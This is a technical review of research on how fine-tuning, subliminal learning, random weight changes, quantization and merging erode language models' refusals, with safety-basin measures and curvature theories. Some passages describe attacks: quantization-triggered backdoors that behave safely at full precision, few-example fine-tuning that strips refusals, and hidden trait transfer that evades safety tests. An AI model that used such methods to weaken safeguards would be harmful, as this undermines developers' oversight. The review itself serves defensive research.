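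Small differences in pre-training can weaken transfer between models. Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia variants, supposedly pre-trained from different random weights, had been reset to the original model's weights after the first step. Only Adam's running averages still reflected the other weights. By the end of pre-training, these variants were as far from the original as models trained on the data in a different order, and preferences transferred to and from them much less well than within one model. The researchers pre-trained replacements for the comparison. They also repeated the original model's pre-training with the same seeds on different hardware, and transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders.

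### Good teachers and good students

Tang and colleagues found that swapping teacher and student often makes a large difference to transfer, so transfer doesn't depend only on how far apart the two models are. One retrained Pythia model passed the dog preference strongly to two others but picked up little from either. Among the OLMo models, the one trained on the C4 web dataset was a comparatively strong teacher, and the one trained on the Dolma dataset was a comparatively strong student.

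The abilities to teach and to learn a trait also develop at different times in pre-training. After 85,000 steps, Pythia-160M was a better teacher than student. The researchers could predict most of the transfer between checkpoints of a single run by multiplying a teacher score by a student score, then adding a bonus for checkpoints close together in training. This formula explained 95% to 98% of the variation in 13 sets of Pythia checkpoints and fitted three of four OLMo runs well. A checkpoint whose copies are poor teachers can therefore look safe from subliminal learning and still pick up a trait from another model's data.

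Part of the signal is simply how often each number comes first in the teacher's sequences. Tang and colleagues built synthetic sequences by drawing every number independently at those first-position frequencies, which removes any pattern within a sequence. The synthetic data kept 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer for Pythia but only 5% to 36% for OLMo, where the rest may depend on which numbers come later, how the numbers follow one another or how they relate to the prompt.

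In a second type of experiment, the student wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. Transfer worked as well between different Pythia-160M models as within one. Across 30 pairs that differed in size or family, 26 showed clear transfer, and in 13 of them the student learned more from another model than from a teacher built on its own base. But the teacher's probabilities include those for the animal's name, even when the text never mentions it. In a version of the training that used only the teacher's top ten tokens, removing animal names sharply reduced same-model transfer and left almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Much of this cross-model transfer may therefore be ordinary learning from visible hints about the animal.

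### Studies that found no cross-model transfer

In Cloud and colleagues' original experiments, by contrast, the preference for owls did not transfer when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Tang and colleagues read exact probabilities from the model and ran thousands of combinations of settings, so they could detect gains of less than one percentage point. A study that asks a student for its favourite animal and counts the answers could easily miss an effect that small. Tang and colleagues' models also had the same or similar tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens), unlike GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

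Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that a shared initialization is required. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Trait transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. They infer that the trait travels through accidental connections in the weights, which the student must share to decode it. The experiment supports a role for accidental structure, but teacher and student had the same noise in every run, so it doesn't show that transfer fails between models that differ.

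### The dispute over low-rank adapters

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, the method researchers usually use for fine-tuning. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was strongest at an intermediate adapter rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction given at the start of a conversation. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. A safety test that uses a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss a trait.

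Tang and colleagues agree with part of this. When they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M with AdamW, they found no transfer at any of eight learning rates. With plain SGD, full fine-tuning passed on preferences for dogs and lions, though less strongly than adapters did, and it noticeably damaged the students' general language ability. So adapters make transfer easier but aren't necessary for it. Adam isn't necessary either, since SGD also worked with adapters once the learning rate was several hundred times higher.

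### What transfer requires

Adding a diff vector requires two models with the same architecture and closely matched units. In practice, the checkpoints must also be near each other in training.

Subliminal learning has fewer requirements. The student needs training data that contains some trace of the teacher's trait, and enough pre-training to respond to that trace. Tang and colleagues show that the teacher and student need not share an initialization, a data order, a pre-training dataset, a size or an architecture. Nobody has yet shown whether number sequences can carry a trait between models with very different tokenizers.

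Transfer through number sequences is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same pre-trained checkpoint. Sharing only the random weights before pre-training strengthened transfer in Pythia but had no detectable effect in OLMo. So a developer who trains on text written by other models faces the most risk from a misbehaving model fine-tuned from the same checkpoint as the student. Using a teacher with a different base should reduce the risk, but much less if the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. The evidence for transfer between different models is about preferences for animals, trees and colours in base models, so the size of the risk for refusals or other safety behaviour is unknown.

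## How far weights can move before safety behaviour fails

Adding a borrowed update changes a model's weights without training it. Researchers can also add random changes to the weights and measure how large these changes can get before the model's refusals fail. This test involves no training, so its result applies to fine-tuning only if fine-tuning changes the weights in a similar way.

### The safety basin

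Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the term "safety basin" after testing four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They drew a random direction and scaled it so that its part in each layer was as long as that layer's weights. They then tested models with weights

original weights + α × scaled direction

for values of α from −0.5 to 0.5. At α = 0.1, the change to each layer is a tenth as long as the layer's weights. The safety measure was the attack success rate on 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, meaning the share of answers that contained no standard refusal phrase.

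The attack success rate stayed at its original level near α = 0, then rose almost all at once further out. Accuracy on three school and university subjects changed more gradually. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights had a wider basin than the 7-billion version.

The VISAGE score summarizes such a curve in one number:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate), for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5

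Peng and colleagues averaged the score over three random directions because using up to eight gave almost the same result. A higher score means that models with nearby weights are safer.

| Model | VISAGE | Attack success rate of the unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 90.4 | 0.38% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85.3 | 0.19% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.0 | 1.15% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.4 or 73.3 | 2.5% |

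Peng and colleagues report two different VISAGE scores for Vicuna without explaining why. Their formula leaves out points where every attack succeeds, so, read literally, it gives a perfect score to any model that refuses everything inside its basin and nothing outside, however narrow the basin is. They describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in later work.

Towards the ends of the range, the attacks counted as successful include both harmful answers and nonsense. At α = −0.25, a copy of Llama 2 with changed weights fluently explained how to create and distribute viruses. At −0.5 and 0.5, it wrote nonsense, which counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. Llama 2 stayed fluent until α was beyond about 0.4 in either direction, so it stopped refusing before its language broke down. Scores from LlamaGuard 2, a separate safety classifier,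 also showed a basin.

A safety basin depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Removing the system prompt lowered the VISAGE score of an earlier Mistral version from 74.1 to 20.8. But small random changes to the weights made some jailbreak prompts designed for a particular model fail. Peng and colleagues tried six of these prompts on Llama 2. Four worked on the original model, but fewer worked on some copies with slightly different weights.

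### What the basin says about fine-tuning

Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE to measure fine-tuning risk in advance, but tested it on only two models. After fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, the attack success rate on all 520 AdvBench requests was 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama 2 had the higher VISAGE score and stayed slightly safer, but it was also safer before fine-tuning, and two models are too few to establish a correlation. The scores were of little use for predicting how much a few harmful examples would damage either model's safety.

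Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones kept both attack success rates below 2%. Peng and colleagues plotted the fine-tuned Llama 2 models on a plane through the original weights and found the mixed-data model inside the basin and the harmful-data model outside it. Because they chose the plane to pass through the failed model, part of the plane had to lie outside the basin. The plot shows where the failure occurred but not why training moved the weights there.

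Later studies have used VISAGE to compare defences. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a score of 56.1 for its method of repairing a fine-tuned model, against 21.1 for ordinary fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) averages the score over 100 random directions instead of three. This makes the score less noisy, but 100 random directions are still very unlikely to include a dangerous one.

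### Most directions and the worst direction

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The researchers added Gaussian noise of the same size to every weight, regardless of layer, and found basins for all these abilities as well as for safety. The safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin in the Llama and Qwen models they tested, but much narrower in the Mistral model.

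Larger models also had wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the one with 0.5 billion weights had hardly any flat region, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. Vision-language models had basins too, which were widest for recognizing text in images and narrower for reasoning and safety.

Different random directions gave almost the same curve, so Chen and colleagues call the result the "most-case" landscape. For the "worst-case" landscape, they used an optimizer to search for the most damaging direction. Every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they tested along that direction.

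Both results can be true of one model. Suppose, for example, that a model has 10 billion weights and stops refusing if they move 0.01 along one particular direction. A random change spreads evenly over all the directions, so its typical component along any one of them is its length divided by 100,000, the square root of 10 billion.

| Change to the weights | Total length | Typical movement along the dangerous direction | Result |
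|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 0.001 | Almost certainly still refuses |
| Chosen | 0.01 | 0.01 | Stops refusing |

The random change would cause failure only if it had a component ten times its typical size, which has about a 1 in 10²³ chance of happening. A change chosen to cause failure could be 10,000 times shorter. Testing thousands of random changes would therefore not reveal the problem, but fine-tuning might cause failure quickly because each step follows a gradient.

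Arpit (2025), in *TPV*, gives a formula for the average case. For small random changes to a trained network, the average squared change in its outputs is approximately

Tr(H × C)

where C describes the sizes and correlations of the weight changes, H describes how strongly the outputs respond to each direction, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. If the noise is the same in every direction, the result depends on the average of H's eigenvalues. A change in the worst direction depends on the largest one. A model with billions of weights can have a tiny average and a very large maximum. Arpit studied prediction errors in general networks and did not measure safety.

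Fine-tuning directions lie between the two extremes. Chen and colleagues compared the original Qwen2.5-7B with three fine-tuned versions. When the original weights were moved toward Qwen's own fine-tuned version, safety behaved much as it did under random noise. The safe region was narrower and its edge steeper when they were moved toward a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Safety collapsed rapidly in the direction of the third version, trained for ten steps on harmful AdvBench examples, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived.

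The safety basin was much narrower along the gradient from insecure code, the kind of data used to produce emergent misalignment, than along the gradient from secure code. General knowledge was about equally robust along both, which is consistent with a model becoming harmful without becoming less capable. But fine-tuning does not follow its first gradient in a straight line, so the comparison covers only the direction in which training begins.

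### A guarantee that is too small

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how much damage any fine-tuning can do. It uses randomized smoothing, which replaces a model's score with the average score of many copies, each with Gaussian noise added to its weights. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then

average score after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − distance / σ)

p is the average score of the noisy copies before fine-tuning, "distance" is the length of the fine-tuning update, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The average score varies smoothly, even though an individual score can jump from 0 to 1, because a small change in the weights only slightly changes the mix of noisy copies.

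The theorem assumes only that the score lies between 0 and 1 and that the noisy copies do well before fine-tuning. It places no conditions on the fine-tuning data or the optimizer. However, the guarantee covers noisy copies on average, so it does not directly apply to a fine-tuned model released without noise.

For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The table shows the bound applied to the distances they report.

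| Distance | Example | Guaranteed safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | – | 83% |
| 0.003 | – | 61% |
| 0.01 | Limit of the "guaranteed region" in the paper | 2% |
| 0.071 | Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0% |
| 3.14 | Fine-tuning on Alpaca | 0% |
| 152 | Qwen's own fine-tuned version | 0% |

The bound is therefore far too loose to certify any of these runs, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They give σ as 0.03 in another passage, but even with that value the bound would guarantee only 14% for the AdvBench run and still nothing for Alpaca.

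Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 moves 7 billion weights a total distance of about 251, so by that measure all the runs in the table lie inside the basin. Chen and colleagues take this to support their view that benign fine-tuning within the basin preserves abilities. But the shortest run in the table used harmful data, and they say safety collapses rapidly in this kind of training, so staying within 251 is clearly not enough to protect safety.

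Even with a better proof, a guarantee based only on distance cannot extend past the nearest unsafe model, whichever direction that model lies in. If harmful training can break refusals by moving the weights 0.071, no such guarantee can cover a harmless run that moves them 3.14. A useful bound would also have to restrict the direction of the move.

### Making the basin wider

To widen the basin, Chen and colleagues add random noise to the weights before computing each gradient, then apply the update to the weights without the noise. They tested this on a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. Ordinary pre-training with AdamW reached a loss of 2.94, and the noisy method reached 2.97. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the loss on the original web text was 3.49 for the AdamW model and 3.37 for the noisy one, so the noisy model had forgotten less. It also learned the new task almost as quickly as the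 AdamW model.

This was a test of general language ability in a small model, and Chen and colleagues did not measure refusals. Their explanation for the benefit is also doubtful. They argue that fine-tuning should do no more harm than random noise, because it is at least meant to improve the model. Yet in the same experiments, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 raised the AdamW model's loss from 3.05 to 3.07, while fine-tuning on web text raised it to 3.51, even though it moved the weights only a hundredth as far. Robustness to noise may help with fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can do more damage than noise.

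The basin widened during pre-training, so Chen and colleagues suggest that training for longer might make models more robust. Springer and colleagues found that very long pre-training eventually made models less robust, but Chen and colleagues' run may have ended before that point.

### Along and across the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured how far the weights could move along two directions. The alignment direction runs from a base model to its safety-trained version. The harmful direction is the one in which fine-tuning on harmful data moves the safety-trained model. The table shows the largest move in each direction, in relative units, that kept the model above their safety threshold.

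| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a "narrow safety basin" and conclude that movement at right angles to the alignment direction quickly destroys safety, but the measurements show this for only one such direction. That harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. In a space with billions of dimensions, so is nearly every other direction, including the random ones that Peng and colleagues found to be safe.

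Their fine-tuning method, AsFT, adds a penalty to the loss for movement across the alignment direction:

total loss = task loss + λ × (length of the update across the alignment direction)²

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned four models to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. On average, ordinary fine-tuning produced unsafe answers to 43.1% of harmful requests, and AsFT reduced this to 7.6%. Accuracy on the news task was almost unchanged, at 87.8% compared with 88.3%.

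Penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead did not make the models safer. This is evidence that direction matters, but a simpler explanation is that the two penalties allow different amounts of total movement. If most of the update is perpendicular to the alignment direction, penalizing perpendicular movement keeps the weights close to the starting checkpoint, while penalizing movement along the alignment direction barely restricts them. Comparing AsFT with a penalty on distance in any direction, set to allow the same total movement, would distinguish between the two explanations.

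### Sensitivity at different checkpoints

Basin measurements at the starting checkpoint may no longer apply once fine-tuning has moved the weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured how the effect of a given change varies from place to place. They define directional sensitivity as the change in a safety score per unit of movement along a chosen direction. For a point α along a straight line, it is

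(score at α + 0.1 − score at α − 0.1) / 0.2

The score comes from a reward model trained to rate how safe an answer is. Along a direction that makes Qwen3-8B safer, the sensitivity fell from 1.01 at α = 0.2 to 0.52 at α = 0.3.

Wang and colleagues also followed Qwen3-8B through fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless instructions from the Dolly dataset. They projected the accumulated weight change onto "danger" directions, which they obtained by training the model on harmful examples. While the projection rose from 0 to about 6, the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The projection then grew more slowly, but the score dropped below 1.

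Llama 2 also declined in two phases, whereas Llama 3.1 declined more evenly when fine-tuned on Alpaca. In every model and dataset where Wang and colleagues list the five most sensitive checkpoints, all five came from the second half of the run. This suggests that a model can lose much of its robustness before its safety score changes much. Fine-tuning it again from that point may do more damage than the same training would have done to the original model.

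Part of the late rise in sensitivity may come from how Wang and colleagues calculate it during training. They divide the change in score between two checkpoints by the movement along the danger direction, so the calculated sensitivity rises when that movement slows, even if other changes to the weights are causing the drop in score. Their straight-line measurements avoid this problem because the weights move in only one direction.

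### Quantization

Developers often change a model's weights without further training, for example through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values, so most weights move to the nearest one. If a group of weights ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, neighbouring values are about 0.013 apart and the typical rounding error is about 0.004. Over 7 billion such weights, these errors produce a Euclidean distance of roughly 320, about a hundred times as far as the Alpaca run moved Qwen2.5-7B.

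Models can still work after such a large change because rounding errors are spread over many directions. Arpit treats quantization as independent random noise with variance δ²/12, where δ is the gap between neighbouring values. Over the same range, an 8-bit format has 255 gaps and a 4-bit format has 15, so at 8 bits δ is 17 times smaller and the average squared effect on the outputs is about 290 times smaller. This approximation works only for small changes, and it describes simple rounding better than methods that choose the rounded weights together.

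Safety can fail even when a quantized model seems to work well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) compares text quality and safety for 51 combinations of models and quantization settings. Eleven used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to limit the damage from rounding. In seven of these, refusal rates fell by about 12 to 68 percentage points while quality held up. A developer who tested only text quality would probably have approved these models.

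One possible reason is that the sample text contains few harmful requests, so losing refusals barely affects the error the method minimises. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual objective, which is to match the original model's numbers or predictions as closely as possible without considering safety separately. Its alternative adds a term that pulls the quantized model towards the safety-trained version and away from the base model. According to the paper, this keeps 4-bit versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models safer without reducing their general abilities.

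Compressing a model's weights through quantization can preserve or improve its safety. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews earlier work in which quantization sometimes strengthened refusals and moderate 4-bit compression preserved or improved trustworthiness. *Q-realign* (2026) uses a quantization step to restore safety after fine-tuning and reports an average harmful score of 7.64%, about five points lower than the strongest alternative it tested.

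An attacker can also exploit the rounding of weights during quantization. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) describes earlier attacks in which the attacker chooses weights so that the model behaves safely at full precision but harmfully after ordinary rounding. Testing the full-precision model does not reveal the problem, so developers who release a quantized model need to test the quantized version.

### Merging

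Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Peng and colleagues tested a simple case, using weighted averages that lie on a straight line between the Llama 2 base model and its chat version. Averages close to the chat model were as safe as the chat model, while the base model was much less safe.

Swapping whole parts of a model gives less predictable results. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copies weight matrices from two safety-trained models into their base versions. Most of the refusal behaviour that transferred came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and little came from attention. Copying a selected subset of these layers gave a better combination of safety and usefulness than copying them all, and the effect of each layer depended on which others were copied with it.

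Many developers merge two separately fine-tuned chat models, but neither experiment tests this. The two models could each refuse reliably while their average lies outside both basins. Testing them before merging would not reveal the problem.

### Is the edge in the weights or in the scoring?

The steep edge in Peng and colleagues' curves comes partly from how they measured safety. They always took the model's most likely next token and marked each answer as either a refusal or a successful attack, so a gradual loss of preference for refusing can appear as a sudden jump. They also tested only about 20 points between −0.5 and 0.5, so a decline spread over a distance of 0.05 would look like a vertical drop.

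Chen and colleagues show that the shape of the curve depends on how performance is measured. When they scored Qwen2.5-7B by the probabilities it gave to answers, the curve was smooth and had no distinct basin, but a flat region appeared when they scored completed tasks as right or wrong. Even with right-or-wrong scoring, performance did not always drop in one clean step at the edge of the flat region. The model's coding score, for example, did not do so as noise increased.

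| Standard deviation of the noise | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.0015 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.0045 | 0.54 |
| 0.0055 | 0.11 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues argue that thresholds cannot fully explain the basin. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, then put the same request to nine copies with random noise in their weights. All of them refused, but in different words. Each always chose its most likely token, so the noise was large enough to change which tokens were most likely without changing the decision to refuse. This is good evidence that the flat region reflects stable behaviour, but it provides little information about the edge, because all nine copies were inside the basin.

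Wang and colleagues' two-phase decline doesn't settle the question, even though their reward model gives graded scores. The model being tested always chose the most likely token, so its score can still fall suddenly if the first few words of an answer switch from refusal to compliance. Their results also come from a training run in which the direction and speed of the weights' movement kept changing.

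Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring the log-probability of refusing minus the log-probability of complying at closely spaced points across the edge. If this difference declined steadily while the refusal rate collapsed, the sharpness would come mainly from the scoring. If it also fell suddenly, the weights themselves would have a sharp boundary. Users face the same danger in either case, because they receive only the answer. But a steady decline would give developers a warning that refusal counts don't, so they could stop fine-tuning before the model began to comply.

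## Why harmless fine-tuning can still damage safety

A large random change to a model's weights usually leaves its refusals intact, because almost none of the change points in a dangerous direction. But fine-tuning on harmless examples can do great damage, even though nothing in the data rewards the model for helping with crimes. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random examples from Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer on HEx-PHI, a standard test, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

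Researchers disagree about the cause. One theory is that the curvature of the new task's loss gradually leads training to change the weights that refusals depend on. Another is that the model uses so many of the same weights for harmless and harmful requests that the damage begins with the first training step. Guo and colleagues argue that the model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal.

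### The reassuring argument

Suppose a model has n weights and its refusals depend on d perpendicular directions in weight space. If fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction, the average share of the update's squared length that falls in those sensitive directions is

d / n

Suppose a model has 7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions. On average, about 1 part in 7 million of a random update's squared length lies in those directions. Suppose also that moving a distance s along any sensitive direction adds 50s² to the safety loss, and that other movements add nothing. An update of length 1 that lies entirely in the sensitive directions then raises the safety loss by 50, while a random update of the same length raises it by about 0.000007 on average.

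Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove a version of this argument before rejecting it. (Max Springer, the first author, is not the Springer of the overtraining study.) For a random update of length η, they show that the average safety loss is about

η² × (sum of the curvatures in all directions) / 2n

A few steep directions therefore hardly matter when n is in the billions.

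The argument requires d to be much smaller than even a few percent of n. If refusals depended equally on 3% of all directions, a random update would put 3% of its squared length in those directions and cause a drop of 1.5 in the example. A bigger problem is that fine-tuning updates aren't random. They come from gradients that pass through the same weights the model uses to read and answer harmful requests.

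### How curvature could bend training towards danger

Max Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. They assume that the starting checkpoint already matches the ideal answers exactly, so no change can improve it. For a small update Δ, the safety loss is then about

½ × Δᵀ × F × Δ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much small changes to the weights alter the probabilities of the model's answers. An appendix weakens the assumption of an exact match, but the weaker version still excludes starting points from which a small step could improve safety in proportion to the step's length.

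Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- F has d large eigenvalues, and the others add up to almost nothing. Safety therefore depends on a few sharply curved directions.
- The new task's first gradient has almost no component in those directions.
- As training follows that gradient, the curvature of the task turns later gradients towards the sensitive directions. The rate of turning, weighted by F, is at least γ.

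Under gradient flow, where the time t is the sum of the step sizes, the position after a short time is

weights(t) ≈ start − t × g + ½ × t² × (H × g)

Here g is the task's gradient and H is its Hessian, both at the starting checkpoint. The term −t × g has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the term with H does, so the drift in those directions grows as t². The safety loss grows as the square of the drift, so it grows as t⁴.

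A model with two weights, x and y, shows how this works. Let

task loss = −x − cxy

safety loss = (k/2) × y²

Both weights start at 0, where the task loss slopes in the x direction but is flat in the y direction. The first step therefore changes only x and leaves safety unchanged. But the slope in the y direction is −cx, so once x has moved, y starts to move too. Under gradient flow, x grows at the rate 1 + cy and y at the rate cx. For short times, x is about t, y is about ct²/2, and the safety loss is about kc²t⁴/8. The table uses k = 100 and c = 0.1.

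| Time t | x | y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16, so a smooth process can look like a sudden failure. If the loss is a fall in average log-probability, the ideal answers are about 12% less probable at t = 1 and 86% less probable at t = 2.

Under the fourth-power law, damage starts slowly. If the task's first gradient pointed partly in a sensitive direction, the drift would grow as t and the safety loss as t², which is much larger than t⁴ at short times. The law predicts faster damage only in comparison with an analysis that expects no drift.

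### What the experiments tested

Max Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They estimated F separately for each weight matrix from the gradients of 100 safe answers, using random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the theory requires. But if each answer contributes one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096 for any model, so only the decline within those 100 is evidence of concentration.

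They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, Δᵀ × F × Δ, from each finished update. A language model rated the harmfulness of the answers to 520 harmful AdvBench requests from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, adapter | Llama, all weights | Llama, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
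| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights were trained, the overlap score separated the bad advice and harmful answers from the harmless data. It did not clearly pick out the Alpaca examples that earlier researchers, comparing gradients, had chosen because they break safety. For low-rank adapters, the score did not track harmfulness well. The ordinary datasets had much lower overlap than the harmful ones, so the score doesn't explain why 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42.

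These experiments test the geometry but not the exponent. The overlap score uses only the finished weights, so it cannot show whether an update pointed in the sensitive directions from the start or turned towards them later. Max Springer and colleagues did not measure the turning rate γ either, because they think it would take too much computation. Software can compute H × g without building the Hessian, as in the forward-mode calculations described earlier, so the harder part is probably finding the sensitive directions accurately.

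Researchers could test the exponent fairly easily by recording the log-probability of refusals at many points early in fine-tuning and measuring how the drop grows with training time. Under the curvature theory, doubling a short training time would make the drop 16 times as large. If the first gradient already overlapped with the sensitive directions, the drop would be about four times as large.

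### Concentrated but not separate

Pruning experiments first suggested that safety depends on a small part of a model. In 2024, Boyi Wei and colleagues found that the regions critical for safety made up about 3% of parameters and 2.5% of ranks, according to *Localizing Safety Alignment*. Removing those weights caused safety to collapse, while removing a random 3% had little effect. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training changed feed-forward weights only minimally, and that these changes specifically affected how models process unsafe inputs. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that gradients from different refusal examples point in nearly the same few directions, so one general example can replace a whole batch.

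The transplant experiments in *Localizing Safety Alignment* suggest that safety behaviour is less concentrated. One experiment, on a 7-billion-weight model, used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained version refused and the base version answered.

| Transplanted weights | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 |
| Feed-forward weights in layers 8–11 | 13 |
| All feed-forward weights | 61 |
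| Feed-forward weights in six of the seven blocks of layers | 64 |

Layers 8–11 were the most effective single block and came first in all six searches for the best combination, across two pairs of models. But they produced only about a fifth as many refusals as the full set of feed-forward weights. In the second pair, this block on its own produced at most 2 refusals out of 30.

Pruning and transplanting can give different results because pruning tests whether weights are necessary for a behaviour, while transplanting tests whether they are sufficient. Removing a few weights may stop a model from refusing, even if refusals also depend on many other weights.

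The degree of concentration also depends on how developers train the model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off 0.2% to 3% of a model's neurons can remove nearly all of its safety training. The paper's training method made four models much more robust to this, and switching off the neurons identified as safety-related then reduced their accuracy on harmless tasks more. Even when researchers can locate refusals in a model, protecting that location may not be enough. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues froze the layers they had identified, but fine-tuning on harmful data still removed refusals through other layers.

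The reassuring argument also depends on the sensitive directions being separate from those that ordinary tasks use. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. They found the strongest directions of the weight change that had turned each base model into its aligned version. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions.

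The useful and harmful updates had similar shares of their squared length in the alignment directions. Keeping the part of the useful update in these directions improved mathematics more than keeping an equally large random part, and keeping the same part of the harmful update preserved more of its harm. When the mathematics data included harmful examples, removing the alignment directions from the resulting update made the model less harmful but also worse at mathematics. The directions therefore seem to have large effects on behaviour in general, rather than on safety alone.

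Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the updates. For the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the reversed alignment update, and all three pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would. They found no linear subspace specific to safety, although they searched only the main directions of particular updates, not every possible subspace.

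These results are compatible with the pruning evidence, because a small set of weights can be essential for refusals and also matter for mathematics. If so, a gradient from mathematics problems would not necessarily avoid the sensitive directions. The results therefore weaken the assumption of initial orthogonality more than the idea that safety is concentrated.

### A flat start

The curvature theory also depends on the safety loss being steep in the sensitive directions. Guo and colleagues agree that the safety loss has few important directions. In their baseline model, the largest Fisher eigenvalues made up 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science questions. But safety training on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals made the safety loss much flatter, reducing those eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers.

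Part of this flattening may only reflect greater confidence. In a choice between refusing and complying, the gradient of a refusal's log-probability is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. Guo and colleagues' measure squares this gradient, so if p rises from 90% to 99%, the measure falls by a factor of 100 even if the model's internal scores are as sensitive to the weights as before. Low curvature at the start therefore doesn't mean the model would resist a larger change.

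Curvature at the starting checkpoint does not appear to control the damage, because the flatter Llama model was only somewhat safer to fine-tune than the original. After 100 Alpaca examples, it gave unsafe answers to 59.6% of harmful requests, compared with 75.4% for the original. Curvature has a much larger effect in the two-weight example, where lowering k from 100 to 1 reduces the safety loss at t = 2 from 2 to 0.02. A Llama version that had received only 256 safety examples went from 0% unsafe answers before fine-tuning to 85.7% afterward. Extra safety training gave the Qwen2.5 models no protection, as the original reached 63.6% and the versions with 256 and 10,000 safety examples reached 72.4% and 67.5%.

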